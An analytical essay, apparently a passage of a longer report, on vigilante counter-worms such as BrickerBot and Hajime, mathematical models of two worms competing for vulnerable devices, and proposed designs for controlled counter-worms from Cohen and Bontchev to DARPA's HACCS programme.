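Very large attacks did become rarer. Akamai, a company that protects websites from floods of traffic, recorded 12 attacks of more than 100 gigabits a second in the last quarter of 2016 and 2 in the first quarter of 2017 (*Q1 2017 State of the Internet / Security Report*, 2017). Janit0r pointed out that there were none in the second quarter. Akamai's *The State of the Internet / Security / Q2 2017* (2017) reports that hundreds of thousands of machines used in attacks had gone offline. This is the kind of change BrickerBot would have produced,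 since huge floods were typical of Mirai.

But Janit0r also wrote that the total number of attacks fell by 28 per cent in the second quarter, whereas Akamai reported a 28 per cent rise after three quarters of decline. That decline began in the third quarter of 2016, before BrickerBot existed. *DDoS activity grows 28% in Q2* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) reported that the number of attacking addresses fell from 595,000 to 11,000. Akamai counted 44,000 in Egypt alone, so the lower figure can't be a worldwide total and probably covers a single country.

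Mirai's losses in early 2017 were heaviest on a few networks in Latin America and Vietnam. Action by the providers themselves remains a better explanation for this than BrickerBot. BrickerBot is a more plausible cause than Hajime, because Janit0r often attacked one provider at a time, but he dated his large campaigns in Asia and Latin America to July and August, months after the losses.

BrickerBot may still have contributed to the lull that F5 noticed, but the improvement did not last, and Janit0r called his own work "only a temporary band-aid". Satori, a new descendant of Mirai, was spreading quickly before he retired, and *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) covers several more.

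### Who bore the cost

Owners lost their devices or connections, and providers had to repair or replace modems. Some security specialists thought this was justified. The Next Web's *IoT devices are intentionally getting bricked by malware and maybe that's okay* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who called such programs "probably the best thing anyone ever invented", and another commenter who felt sorry for the buyers. *AntibIoTic* (2017), which proposes a protective worm, acknowledges that BrickerBot permanently stops insecure devices from causing trouble but does not count this as securing them.

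Disabling some devices is also far more dangerous than disabling a home camera. Dark Reading's *Why Bricking Vulnerable IoT Devices Comes with Unintended Consequences* warns that a medical monitor or infusion pump that suddenly shut off could endanger a patient. BrickerBot is not known to have injured anyone, but Janit0r often did not know what he was disabling. He admitted that the login names on some of the cameras he attacked suggested they belonged to airports and other important facilities. He also linked his August campaign to an outage in Venezuela that cut off a few million mobile phone users. If he was right, the campaign left many people who had never owned an insecure camera unable to call for help.

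Janit0r's farewell also made it easier for others to attack the same devices, because he published much of the code he had used to break into them. Wifatch's authors had withheld theirs. LevelBlue thought other botnets were very likely to adopt Janit0r's techniques. In June 2019, Larry Cashdollar discovered Silexbot, another program built to destroy such devices, whose author claimed to be a 14-year-old boy (Cashdollar, 2019).

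## Mathematical models of a race between two worms

BrickerBot attacked from machines that Janit0r already controlled, so he could speed it up only by capturing more of them. A counter-worm gains attackers automatically as it spreads, and so does the worm it targets. Under some strong assumptions, a few equations are enough to work out which worm ends up with more machines. The outcome depends mostly on how late the counter-worm starts, whether it can enter machines the other worm has already infected, and whether its copies survive a restart.

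### Growth of a single worm

Suppose that N machines on the internet have a certain flaw and that a worm has infected I of them. Each infected machine sends r probes a second to addresses picked at random from A possible ones. A probe has a chance of N/A of reaching a machine with the flaw, and a fraction (N − I)/N of those machines are still uninfected. Multiplying these together gives the number of new infections per second:

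dI/dt = βI(N − I)/N, where β = rN/A

Here β is the number of machines that one copy of the worm infects per second at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine it finds is uninfected. Epidemiologists use the same equation for a disease in a population where any two people are equally likely to meet.

Take 500,000 vulnerable machines, 10 probes a second and the 2³² addresses (about 4.3 billion) of IPv4, the older and still common internet addressing system. Then β is 0.00116 per second, so each copy infects another machine about every 14 minutes, and the number of infections doubles every ln 2/β seconds, or about 10 minutes. The equation has an exact solution:

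I(t) = I₀e^(βt) / (1 + (I₀/N)(e^(βt) − 1)), where I₀ is the number infected at the start

Starting from a single copy, the worm reaches half the machines in a little over three hours and 99 per cent about an hour later. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, use ln N/β as a rough deadline for any countermeasure. The deadline is about seven hours for a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 targets and a β of 1.8 per hour. Their version of the equation, which adds a term for patching, fitted Code Red's measured growth fairly well.

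The worm keeps scanning after it has run out of targets. In the example, 500,000 machines then send a total of 5 million probes a second. Every address on the internet, used or not, receives one about every 14 minutes, or about 100 a day. This is close to the rate that Rapidity Networks' honeypots recorded from Hajime. If each machine sent 93 pings a second, as one machine infected with Welchia did in Hong Kong, the total would be more than 46 million a second.

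### When each worm locks the other out

Many worms close the hole they came through, a practice Weaver and Ellis call standard among attackers. Slammer, which infected more than 90 per cent of its targets within 10 minutes in 2003, closed the hole simply by tying up the program it had attacked.

Let M be the number of machines with the malicious worm, C the number with the counter-worm, and U the number that neither has reached. If both worms use the same flaw and spread equally fast, and neither can enter the other's machines, then:

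dM/dt = βMU/N

dC/dt = βCU/N

At any moment both numbers are growing by the same percentage, so the ratio of M to C never changes. If the counter-worm has 10 copies at release and the malicious worm has 1,000, the counter-worm ends with 10 out of every 1,010 machines, which is about 1 per cent, or about 5,000 of the 500,000. The calculation assumes that nobody patches or restarts a machine. A malicious worm starting from one copy would reach 1,000 in only about 100 minutes, whereas Welchia appeared a week after Blaster.

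Weaver and Ellis ran 100 simulations of a faster worm that sent 200 probes a second, with 300,000 machines vulnerable to it. They released a single copy of the counter-worm when the malicious one had infected 0.01 per cent of the machines, or 30, which would take such a worm about four minutes. In the median run the counter-worm saved less than 3 per cent of the machines. Releasing it at 0.1 per cent or later made almost no difference.

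The fixed ratio gives a slightly higher figure of 1 in 31, or 3.2 per cent. The two figures differ because a lone copy may, by chance, be slow to infect its first machine, and the few runs in which it is quick pull the average above the median. Chance matters even more in a simultaneous release, for which Weaver and Ellis give an expected saving of 50 per cent. If each worm starts from one copy and every copy is equally likely to make the next infection, all possible splits of the machines are about equally likely.

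Releasing a counter-worm within four minutes would require an automatic trigger. According to Weaver and Ellis, the best worm detectors of the time raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. A detector connected to a prepared counter-worm would therefore have released it about once a day when no worm was spreading.

Speed can make up for a late start. If the counter-worm spreads k times as fast, its percentage growth is always k times the other's, and so:

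C/C₀ = (M/M₀)^k, where C₀ and M₀ are the numbers at release

If the counter-worm is twice as fast, its 10 copies end with about 321,000 machines, or 64 per cent, against the malicious worm's 179,000. It must be about 1.8 times as fast to get half the machines. Weaver and Ellis reply that any trick that speeds up a counter-worm is also available to the malicious author, so defenders should assume equal speeds. That assumption is prudent for planning, but Blaster's author did not use the tricks available, and Welchia scanned much faster than Blaster.

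The counter-worm can also have the head start. Suppose it already runs on 40,000 devices, about the size of Hajime's network, and receives a new exploit once a malicious worm has used it to infect 1,000 machines. If both worms spread at the same speed, the malicious one ends up with only about 13,000 of the 500,000 machines. This is the best argument from the equations for keeping a counter-worm running permanently. Its author still has to supply the exploit in time, which Hajime's author did not always do.

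### When the counter-worm can enter infected machines

The result is very different if the malicious worm leaves its way in open. Assume that the counter-worm can enter any machine without a copy of itself, that it always removes the malware it finds, and that it closes the hole for good. At equal speeds:

dM/dt = βMU/N − βCM/N

dC/dt = βC(U + M)/N

Since U + M equals N − C, the second line is the equation for a single worm. The counter-worm therefore spreads as it would if the malicious worm did not exist, and it eventually infects every machine no matter how late it starts.

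It may do so only after most of the harm is done, however. The first line shows that the malicious worm keeps growing until the counter-worm's copies outnumber the untouched machines. If 10 copies are again released against 1,000, the malicious worm peaks at about 410,000 machines two hours after the release. The counter-worm takes another hour and 40 minutes to reach 99 per cent of the machines. By then the malicious worm's operator could have stolen passwords from most of them or used them in a large attack.

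Shakkottai and Srikant solved equations of this kind for a worm like Code Red, starting with 25 infected machines. They compared a fixed bank of servers handing out a patch with a peer-to-peer system in which every patched machine can pass the patch on, starting from 10 machines:

| How the patch spreads | Most machines infected at once | Time until the infection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed servers | 230,000 | 25 hours |
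| Peer-to-peer, as fast as the worm | 110,000 | 14 hours |
| Peer-to-peer, twice as fast | 1,800 | 5 hours |

The figure of 1,800 depends on the patch starting to spread early. If it had started about two and a half hours later, when the worm had 2,500 copies, the formula would give a peak of about 108,000.

The paper notes that its peer-to-peer equations also describe a patching worm, but the system it recommends does not break into machines. The machines belong to subscribers of a patch provider, and they request the patch from one another and check that it is genuine before installing it. The patch can therefore spread exponentially, without a worm, through machines that their owners have enrolled.

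The largest number infected at one time also understates the harm, because it leaves out machines that the malware had infected and then lost. In *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy simulated 1,000 vulnerable machines on a network with realistic delays. When they released both worms at the same time and at equal speed, the malicious worm infected up to 35 per cent of the machines at some point. When the counter-worm was twice as fast, this fell to 2 per cent.

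They also found support for Weaver and Ellis's point about copied tricks. A counter-worm that aimed 60 per cent of its probes at its own local network limited a randomly scanning malicious worm to 2.2 per cent of the machines. When the malicious worm also aimed half its probes locally, the counter-worm could at best limit it to 80 per cent. Their equations were off by about a third in these runs, so the exact figures are less reliable than the contrast between them.

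*WORM vs. WORM* (Castaneda, Sezer and Xu, 2004) tried to shorten the delay by converting a captured worm into a counter-worm that disinfects the machines the original infected. It tested several ways of spreading in simulations of Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, and reported that the method was effective but had important limitations. A converted worm that scans the same way as the original would spread at about the same speed, so the equal-speed results would apply, and the original would infect a fairly large share of the machines first even with no delay.

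Nicol and Liljenstam, in *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, proved that active defences, which patch other people's machines or remove or isolate infected ones, can be strictly ranked by effectiveness. They also measured how much total bandwidth these defences use and how much scanning they generate at their peak. Shakkottai and Srikant report that an earlier comparison, from 2004, by the same two researchers favoured patching worms. In that comparison, filters that block a worm's traffic matched patching worms only when the filters covered 89 per cent of machines. But Nicol and Liljenstam acknowledged the legal and ethical problems of active defences, and suggested using them first on dedicated networks owned by one company or agency.

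If a worm sends P random probes across an internet of A addresses, the chance that all of them miss a particular address is about e^(−P/A). To reach 99 per cent of the vulnerable machines, it must therefore send about 4.6 probes for every address, or 20 billion in all, however fast it spreads. A worm that stopped there would generate fairly little traffic, but one that holds all 500,000 machines and keeps scanning sends 432 billion probes a day, more than 20 times that total.

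Code Red's copies stopped scanning on a set date and began attacking a website. A counter-worm released after that would have created a second wave of scanning as large as the first. A counter-worm's copies also have no simple way to detect when the job is finished, so the stopping rule matters. Welchia's was set to take effect four and a half months after its release.

### When a restart reopens the machine

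On routers and cameras, neither worm keeps a machine for long. Assume again that each worm locks the other out, but that restarts remove the malicious worm's copies at a rate μ₁ and the counter-worm's at a rate μ₂, leaving the machine open to both. If their infection rates are β₁ and β₂, then:

dM/dt = β₁MU/N − μ₁M

dC/dt = β₂CU/N − μ₂C

The ratio R = β/μ is the number of machines that one copy would infect in its lifetime if every vulnerable machine were open. A worm dies out if its R is below 1. If its R is above 1 and it has no competitor, it spreads until only a fraction 1/R of the vulnerable machines is open. Each copy then infects, on average, one other machine before it disappears, so the number of infected machines stays level.

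If a few copies of a counter-worm enter a network where the malicious worm has reached this level, each copy infects R₂/R₁ other machines, because the open fraction is 1/R₁. If R₂ is larger than R₁, the counter-worm grows and reduces the open fraction towards 1/R₂. Each malicious copy then infects fewer than one other machine, and the malicious worm dies out despite its head start. A counter-worm with the lower ratio also dies out, even if it was there first.

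A head start does affect how long this takes. If the two worms have equal infection rates, the ratio of C to M grows in proportion to e^((μ₁ − μ₂)t). Suppose half the malicious copies disappear within 5.6 hours and half the counter-worm's within 6.9 hours, the median lifetimes of Hajime's copies before and after its author gave it some persistence. The counter-worm would need more than 16 days to go from being outnumbered 100 to 1 to outnumbering the malicious worm 100 to 1.

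The counter-worm must also keep scanning after it has won. If it stopped, restarts would reopen half its machines in 6.9 hours, and any remaining malicious copy could start doubling again about every 10 minutes. Even with constant scanning at 5 million probes a second, a restarted machine stays open for an average of 14 minutes before the counter-worm returns. Reducing that to one minute would take about 72 million probes a second.

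Mirai was close to dying out in early 2018. According to these equations, Hajime could have eliminated it by protecting only about one in 300 of the devices still vulnerable to Mirai, if Mirai's operators had not kept restarting its spread.

*Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena* (Zheng, Lu and Xu, 2016) models a more general contest in which no machine is ever immune. Each machine is either secure or compromised. Secure machines run a white worm that cures their compromised neighbours, and compromised machines attack their secure neighbours. The cure rate f(x) and the attack rate g(x) both depend on x, the fraction of a machine's neighbours that are secure.

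The paper derives the conditions under which a side that holds the whole network keeps it. A fully secure network recovers from a small outbreak if f(1), the rate at which a machine is cured when all its neighbours are secure, exceeds −g′(1), which is how quickly the attack rate rises as the first neighbours become compromised. A fully compromised network stays compromised if f′(0), which is how quickly the cure rate rises as the first neighbours become secure, is less than g(0), the attack rate when all neighbours are compromised. In the simplest case, where f is proportional to the number of secure neighbours and g to the number of compromised ones, the faster side wins from any starting point.

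With other choices of f and g, both conditions can hold at once, and the result then depends on the starting numbers. Zheng and colleagues point out that a defender might therefore do better to clean some machines by hand before releasing the worm. They also found that the contest can become chaotic, which would make its course practically impossible to predict. Nobody has observed this on a real network, but the mathematical possibility is a reason to distrust confident forecasts. They wanted firewalls to keep white worms inside the defender's own network by recognising the worm's signature and blocking it from leaving.

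### A counter-worm that asks first

Proposals for gentler counter-worms often have the worm prompt the owner to fix the device before fixing it itself. *Ethics in rotten apples* (Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues, 2023) models this idea, following a suggestion in the AntibIoTic paper. The white worm enters a device and stays dormant while it prompts the owner to update. Owners respond at a rate γ. If the owner has not acted, the worm becomes active at a rate ε, spreads from the device for a while, and then forces the update, which removes both worms and makes the device immune. The malicious worm can infect a device at any time before the update.

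The higher the ratio ε/γ, the less the worm waits for owners to update their devices. When every device could reach every other, the botnet almost disappeared over a wide range of this ratio. Owners secured most of the devices when the ratio was low, but the worm took over that work as it rose. On a network with random links, the worm spread only if the ratio was high enough, because a copy never passes itself on if the device's owner updates first. On a network where some devices had far more links than others, more than 20 per cent of the devices were still in the botnet after the white worm had died out.

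The botnet's peak size depended on how quickly owners responded. If they were slow, the malicious worm held nearly the whole network at some point, even when the white worm later removed it. Bonacina and colleagues concluded that either the owner or the white worm has to act very quickly, so a white worm can't be "ethical" in this sense for long.

In the running example, if each copy waits an average of one day before spreading and no owner responds, the counter-worm's doubling time rises from 10 minutes to about an hour and three quarters. The malicious worm could multiply a thousandfold in that time. An average wait of one hour gives a doubling time of 26 minutes, which is still far too slow, and an hour is little notice for an owner who is asleep or at work.

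The figure of 20 per cent deserves less weight than this conclusion. Worms such as Hajime scan the whole internet, so assuming that every device can reach every other is closer to their behaviour than assuming a fixed set of links. The paper also gives its unequal network an exponent of 10, which would make highly connected devices extremely rare, so that network is a doubtful model of real home networks. The model also assumes that an update protects a device permanently. If waiting is too slow even on that generous assumption, it would be harder still to justify on routers that lose their protection at every restart.

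### Where the field data disagree

All these equations assume that copies probe at a steady rate and that the network delivers the probes. Wei, Mirkovic and Swany (2005), in *Distributed Worm Simulation with a Realistic Internet Model*, note that scanning speed varies with the machine and its network's defences, and that heavy scanning can overload links and make routers fail. Welchia's pings had this effect inside organisations. Congestion slows both worms, but a counter-worm released late has to spread through a network that the first worm has already congested. Weaver and Ellis add that a counter-worm released at the same moment as Slammer would have been just as disruptive until it stopped spreading.

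The takeover equations also require the counter-worm to enter every infected machine and repair it immediately. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy assume that the worm carries the patch and that no restart is needed. Welchia met neither condition, and its repair often failed. The equations predict that a counter-worm as fast as Welchia would have eliminated Blaster within days, but Blaster was still active a year later.

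For routers, the equations with restarts are more accurate, since both Mirai and Hajime close Telnet and disappear when the power goes off, but copies do not disappear at the constant rate that the equations assume. If half of Hajime's copies disappeared in 5.6 hours at a constant rate, only about 5 per cent would last a day, but the Maryland team found that 18 per cent did. Some devices evidently restart very often and others hardly ever, so the average lifetime of a copy is a poor guide to how well a counter-worm protects any particular owner.

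The models fail most clearly in predicting that one worm should displace the other. Hajime, Mozi and the descendants of Mirai have been infecting the same general kinds of device for years, and none has eliminated the rest. The equations assume a single pool of machines that both worms enter in the same way, but Hajime and Mozi mostly entered different devices by different methods. A counter-worm can displace malware only from machines that both can enter, so even a much faster Hajime would not have reached most of Mozi's devices.

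## Designs for a counter-worm that stays under control

Equations can predict how far a counter-worm spreads, but its author also has to decide which machines it may enter, what it may change there and how it will stop. Researchers have proposed designs since the 1980s. Some wait for permission, while others break in as malware does and then limit what the counter-worm can do. There is no public record of anyone releasing a break-in design on strangers' machines.

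### Cohen's useful viruses

The argument began with computer viruses, which attach copies of themselves to other programs, while worms travel on their own. Fred Cohen, the American computer scientist who gave viruses a mathematical definition in 1984, thought self-replication had useful applications. WeLiveSecurity's *The good virus white knight or red queen* (2011) traces the suggestion to his books *A Short Course on Computer Viruses* and *It's Alive!*. He also offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, and the reward was still unpaid when Computer Knowledge's *Are There Good Viruses?* described it.

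Cohen's first example was a virus that would compress every program it infected, to save disk space. A later one, from 1991, was closer to a counter-worm. Its copies would travel around a network deleting temporary files and doing similar chores. Each copy would enter a machine only if the administrator had created a particular file there as an invitation, and an administrator could get rid of the program by deleting that file. Copies that did too little work would be shut down automatically, to limit their number.

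Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, answered Cohen in a 1994 conference paper, *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* He had asked members of an internet forum why they disliked the idea of beneficial viruses, and he sorted their replies into 12 objections. He thought Cohen's maintenance program answered several of them but not all. The program recognised an invitation only by the name of the file, which anybody could copy, and it had no way to prove its identity to the machine. An attacker could easily have removed the safety check and added something malicious. The program was also unnecessary, because computers could already delete temporary files on a schedule.

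Bontchev believed the two sides disagreed mainly because they meant different things by "virus". Cohen's definition is so broad that it covers an ordinary disk-copying program when somebody uses it to copy the disk it is stored on. Useful viruses are easy to find under that definition, but we learn little from them about programs that spread without permission.

### Bontchev's objections and the best replies

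Bontchev did not reject self-replication altogether. He proposed a system in which a program spreads only by signed invitation:

1. A company publishes the program, along with a public key for checking that copies are genuine.
2. An administrator who wants it posts a signed request that names the program, the site and the way in.
3. The nearest of several linked repositories sends a copy.
4. The copy proves its identity to the machine before it installs itself.
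5. If the administrator agrees, the site then passes copies on to others that ask.

This system supplies the best reply to most of the objections, though often only for a program that has been invited.

The first objection concerned control. An author cannot predict which machines a virus will reach, so nobody can test it on all of them, and it may reach a type of computer that did not exist when it was written. Faulty copies are very hard to recall. With signed invitations, the program enters a machine only if somebody asks for it, and its author can send every copy a signed order to update or stop. Signed updates later reached nearly all of Hajime's network, but the order that shut down Mozi did not reach some copies.

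Replication also uses other people's disk space, memory and processor time. Bontchev replied that a well-designed program would keep only one copy on each machine, and that its value to the machine's owner would far outweigh the resources it used. That is fair to an owner who benefits, but Welchia and Hajime placed much of their load on networks and devices that had nothing to gain. A program that waited for invitations would avoid this because it would not have to scan for targets.

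Defenders would have trouble recognising a good virus. Cohen himself had proved that no program can reliably tell viruses from everything else, and many security tools raise an alarm whenever a file changes. Bontchev observed that a false alarm can be as harmful as a real infection, because people spend the same time investigating it. He proposed a program that leaves other files alone and carries a signature that security software can check. This would satisfy an administrator who had invited the program, but it would hardly have reassured the State Department, which had no reason to trust whoever wrote Welchia.

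Some programs also refuse to run once a virus has altered them. Asking for permission just before infecting a program can be dangerous. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer on which a virus stops to ask whether it may infect a program that a patient urgently needs. He therefore wanted administrators to read the specifications and decide in advance. Faults would still be possible, but the risk would be about the same as with any other new software.

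Bontchev noted that altering other people's data without authorisation is generally considered unethical, and is illegal in many countries, even when it does good. Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, made the same objection to patching worms, which he thought appealed to people because they "turn a Byzantine social problem into a fun technical problem". The objection does not apply if the owner has invited the worm in. Otherwise, the best reply is that an infected machine harms other people, so its owner's wishes are not the only ones that count. This is a reasonable argument for entering a machine that is attacking others, but a much weaker one for entering a machine that is only vulnerable, and most of the designs would enter both.

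Finally, someone could add a malicious payload to a good virus and let it spread. Bontchev replied that machines would accept only signed copies, so an attacker who stole the replication code would still have to persuade people to invite the altered program. Signing doesn't offer this protection if the counter-worm breaks into machines, because anyone who copies its exploit can use it just as well.

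Some of Bontchev's correspondents also asked why the program had to replicate at all, when an ordinary one could do the same job. He found few tasks for which replication was better. His most successful example was an antivirus package for a company network. Whenever a workstation logged in, the package checked which version the workstation had and offered to copy over a newer one. Users could refuse, but the network would then deny them access. Several antivirus companies already sold software that worked like this, and it met all of his conditions. It is also much the same as the patch management that Weaver and Ellis later recommended instead of a counter-worm.

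Another of his examples shows that a worm can get out of control even on machines where it has permission to run. In 1982, two researchers at Xerox described a program that spread to idle workstations on the company's own research network and used them to compute animations. The program did not check whether each copy was intact. Worms left running overnight often got out of control, and damaged copies crashed machines across the network, so the researchers ended the experiments.

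Bontchev's system answers the objections well, but it can't reach neglected machines because their owners will not post signed invitations.

### Nematodes

Dave Aitel, a former US National Security Agency computer scientist who ran the security company Immunity, thought companies could avoid this problem by releasing worms on their own networks. In *Nematodes* (2005), he named these controlled worms after the small worms that gardeners use against pests. A company may legally attack its own computers, so his worms would have the owner's consent, which Welchia did not.

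He also argued for replication. Companies usually look for vulnerable machines with a scanner at a fixed point, but a large network has internal barriers that the scanner can't reach past. The scanner may also miss laptops that connect only briefly, and its results are soon out of date. A worm turns each machine it reaches into another scanner, including machines on the far side of a barrier.

Aitel proposed several ways to keep the worm inside the company's network:

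- The worm carries a list of addresses it may attack.
- It carries a more detailed map, which he called a "whitegraph", that permits an attack on one group of addresses only from another specified group.
- It asks a "nematoken" server before each attack. The worm looks up a name containing the target's address and attacks only if the server confirms that the name exists.
- It looks for a management program that the company has already installed on its machines.

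A simple list of approved addresses is unreliable because many organisations and homes use the same private addresses. A worm that left the building on an employee's laptop could find an approved address on somebody else's network. The token server is a better safeguard because it is supposed to answer only requests from approved networks, so the stray copy would get no reply and would not attack. Switching the server off should also stop all further spread, and none of the worms released on the internet could be stopped that way. But Aitel described no signature on the server's answers, so anyone who could forge them might be able to send the worm wherever they liked.

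Building a worm turned out to be much easier than building the controls, which an attacker could leave out. Aitel's software converted a simple exploit into a working worm of less than 280 bytes in under five minutes, but this first version could only replicate. Aitel acknowledged that reading a whitegraph was a complex job for such a small program, that cleverer worms would be much larger, and that keeping a log of what they had done would be difficult.

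Seltzer (2005), in *Kill Pests, Dont Spread Them*, replied that a company should install a management system and block any machine that is not enrolled in it. He added that a well-secured machine would let the worm in only if the company had given it the necessary rights, and the worm would then hardly differ from ordinary management software. His argument seems right for machines the company knows about. Aitel's worm might still find machines it has forgotten, though reporting them would be safer than breaking in and restarting them.

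Seltzer mistakenly credited nematodes with slow spread and human checks at many steps. Aitel had listed those as advantages of exploits that people run by hand.

*Nematodes* (Naraine, 2005) reports on Aitel's demonstration at a conference in Kuala Lumpur. Aitel called the work a "research-level proof of concept" and predicted that companies would be able to buy such technology within five years. There is no sign that nematodes were ever used on a working company network.

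### A manufacturer's "white" Mirai

After Mirai's attacks in 2016, several researchers considered using its published code against it. J. A. Jerkins proposed a government-supervised version that would spread between devices as Mirai did. In *Hey, you, keep away from my device*, Cao, Guan and colleagues (2017) objected that such a worm would strain small devices, might not reach them before the original Mirai did, and would be illegal without consent from the owner or the manufacturer.

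They proposed that the manufacturer run the system, and they moved all the scanning to its server. The server logs in to a vulnerable device with the factory password and installs a program that kills Mirai and closes the ports Mirai uses. The program does not look for other devices, so strictly speaking it is not a worm, and an error on one device cannot spread to the next. The manufacturer can stop new installations by turning off the server.

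A restart erases the program, as it does Wifatch and Hajime, but here the server monitors the protected devices, each of which sends it a signal every minute. If the server receives no signal for 70 seconds, it searches for the device and installs the program again, which took about 10 seconds in tests. A device that comes back at the same address should therefore be protected again within about 80 seconds. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mirai took 98 seconds to infect a newly connected device. That leaves a margin of only about 18 seconds, although the reinfection times Griffioen measured in 2018 suggest that the server would usually have had much longer. If the device came back at a different address, the server would have to search a whole range of addresses, and the 10-second figure would not apply.

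Mirai closes ports after it infects a device, so the server can't get in. The manufacturer and the customer then agree on a time for a restart. The customer visits a web page, which reveals roughly where the device is on the internet, and then restarts the device so that the server can get in before Mirai does. This is the only part of the design that involves consent, and it depends on owners who have little reason to help. Cao and colleagues explain that recalls fail because an infected camera still works and its owner doesn't want the trouble of sending it back. Restarting a camera is less trouble, but the owner still has to know about the problem and care enough to act.

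The server is meant to protect only the manufacturer's own products. It tries the passwords used on those products, and the installed program then checks what kind of device it is on. Because this check happens after the break-in, if the device turns out to be another company's product, the server has already entered it without permission.

The system's server can install a program on any unprotected device it can log in to, so somebody who took over the server could presumably replace the protective program with a malicious one. Cao and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that nobody could abuse the system because they removed Mirai's attack code.

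They tested the system on a single Dahua video recorder, with their own modified scanner standing in for Mirai. The system installed the program, kept the scanner out and recovered from a restart. They acknowledged that closing the recorder's web port would also block the owner from its web page. They planned to approach manufacturers about using the system, and accepted that it would need a legal framework permitting it.

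### AntibIoTic

*AntibIoTic*, also from 2017, proposes a more ambitious system that uses infected devices to find others to infect. A device that discovers a weak password reports it to a central server, which uses it to break in. The search grows with the number of infected devices, as in a worm, but no device can infect another by itself. Shutting down the server should therefore stop the spread.

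Once inside, the program removes other malware, blocks the usual ways in and tries to notify the owner. If the owner secures the device, the program removes itself. Otherwise, it tries to make itself survive restarts, to change the administrator's password or to install newer firmware, and removes itself once one of these fixes has made the device safe. If a restart erases it first, the server watches for the device to come back and infects it again.

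Leaving after the repair is an improvement on Wifatch and Hajime, which had to stay on a device to protect it. But the lasting repairs are the riskiest. A firmware update that fails halfway can leave a router unable to start, and the proposal does not explain how an owner would learn the new password. The simulations of "ethical" worms also suggest that any wait long enough to be useful to owners would let the malware spread far ahead of the counter-worm.

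*AntibIoTic* is unusually frank in admitting that breaking in without consent is illegal in several countries and that its white botnet "could always being hacked". It asks owners to trust the administrators, and in return proposes publishing all the code and ideally limiting the administrators to two powers: shutting down the whole network and releasing a single device. That limit conflicts with the rest of the design, in which the server also sends new modules and commands to every device. With only those two powers, administrators couldn't fix a bug or respond to new malware.

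Publishing all the code would let outsiders check what the program does, but it would also give anyone a complete tool for breaking into the same devices. Wifatch's authors withheld part of their code to avoid this. The proposal was only a concept when it appeared and left full implementation and testing for later.

### Worms with a limited lifespan

Shingo Yamaguchi, a computer scientist at Yamaguchi University in Japan, started from Hajime and tried to fix the problem that it stays on devices indefinitely. In *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets* (2020), he gave the worm a lifespan, after which each copy deletes itself, and "secondary infectivity", the ability to enter a device that Mirai has already infected. He simulated the worm's spread against Mirai with a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which tokens, here representing devices and worms,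 move between states according to fixed rules.

A short lifespan reduced the number of copies left behind. A worm that was good at entering infected devices worked whatever its lifespan, but the success of a less capable one depended on how long it lived. Yamaguchi (2020), in *Botnet Defense System and Its Basic Strategy Against Malicious Botnet*, concluded from such results that a defender needs to launch only a few worms if they live long or are good at entering infected devices, and otherwise should launch as many as possible.

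The equations for worms on routers help explain this. In the example used earlier, a copy infects one new device about every 14 minutes at first. Suppose that every copy starts with a full lifespan and that a device becomes vulnerable again when the copy on it expires. With a lifespan of one hour, each copy infects about four others before it expires. The worm then never dies out, and it occupies about three quarters of the devices at any time. To make it die out by itself, the author would have to set the lifespan below 14 minutes. But a worm with such a short lifespan can't spread far from a few copies, so the defender has to launch many copies at the start. It might then be simpler to install the program from a central server, as Cao and colleagues suggested.

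A fixed end date for all copies, like Welchia's, would prevent endless renewal, as long as each copy checks the date while running. With either method, a router loses its protection when the program expires, unless the program has made a lasting repair.

Secondary infectivity is harder to achieve on real devices than in a simulation, where the researcher can choose its value. Cao and colleagues left for future work the problem of entering a device that Mirai has closed, and suggested looking for a flaw in Mirai itself.

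Yamaguchi has since built these worms into a larger system that monitors a network for botnets, chooses a strategy, and then releases and directs the worms. The final report on his 2019–2024 research grant, in the Japanese database KAKEN, states that the project implemented the system. His project page, *Botnet Defense System*, updated in October 2025, mentions a prototype. Neither source reports a trial on devices in ordinary use.

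### DARPA's HACCS programme

The largest known effort came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems* (2017) invited companies and universities to develop software agents that could enter networks infected by botnets and disable the malware. The programme, known as HACCS, was meant to work even when the networks' owners were unaware of the infection.

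The official in charge, Angelos Keromytis, cited Welchia and Hajime in his slides for prospective bidders, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* (2017), as examples of an approach that was "feasible in principle but unreliable and unsafe". He argued that something like it was still necessary because other responses were slow and costly, and most infected machines were outside American jurisdiction.

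HACCS divided the work into three technical problems, with a fourth team to combine the results. Researchers first had to find infected networks and identify the devices on them. They then had to produce exploits for known flaws that would let an agent in without disturbing anything. Finally, they had to build agents that could find their own way through an unfamiliar network to the infected device, or to a point from which they could block its traffic. DARPA set targets for three phases of 16 months each:

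| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses characterised | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying networks | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Exploits for known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated network layouts | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the agent's code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | – | formally specified | formally verified |

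An accuracy of 95 per cent may be too low for this purpose. DARPA gave one figure without separating missed infections from false alarms. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million networks are infected and that the detector classifies 95 per cent of both infected and clean networks correctly. It would find 9,500 of the 10,000 infected networks and wrongly flag 49,500 clean ones. About five out of six agents would then break into a network with nothing to remove. DARPA evidently expected some mistakes, because it wanted agents to shut themselves down cleanly if they found no botnet. It also wanted exploits that would do no damage if the device had been wrongly identified. That requirement would have prevented the crashes that Welchia caused on American web servers.

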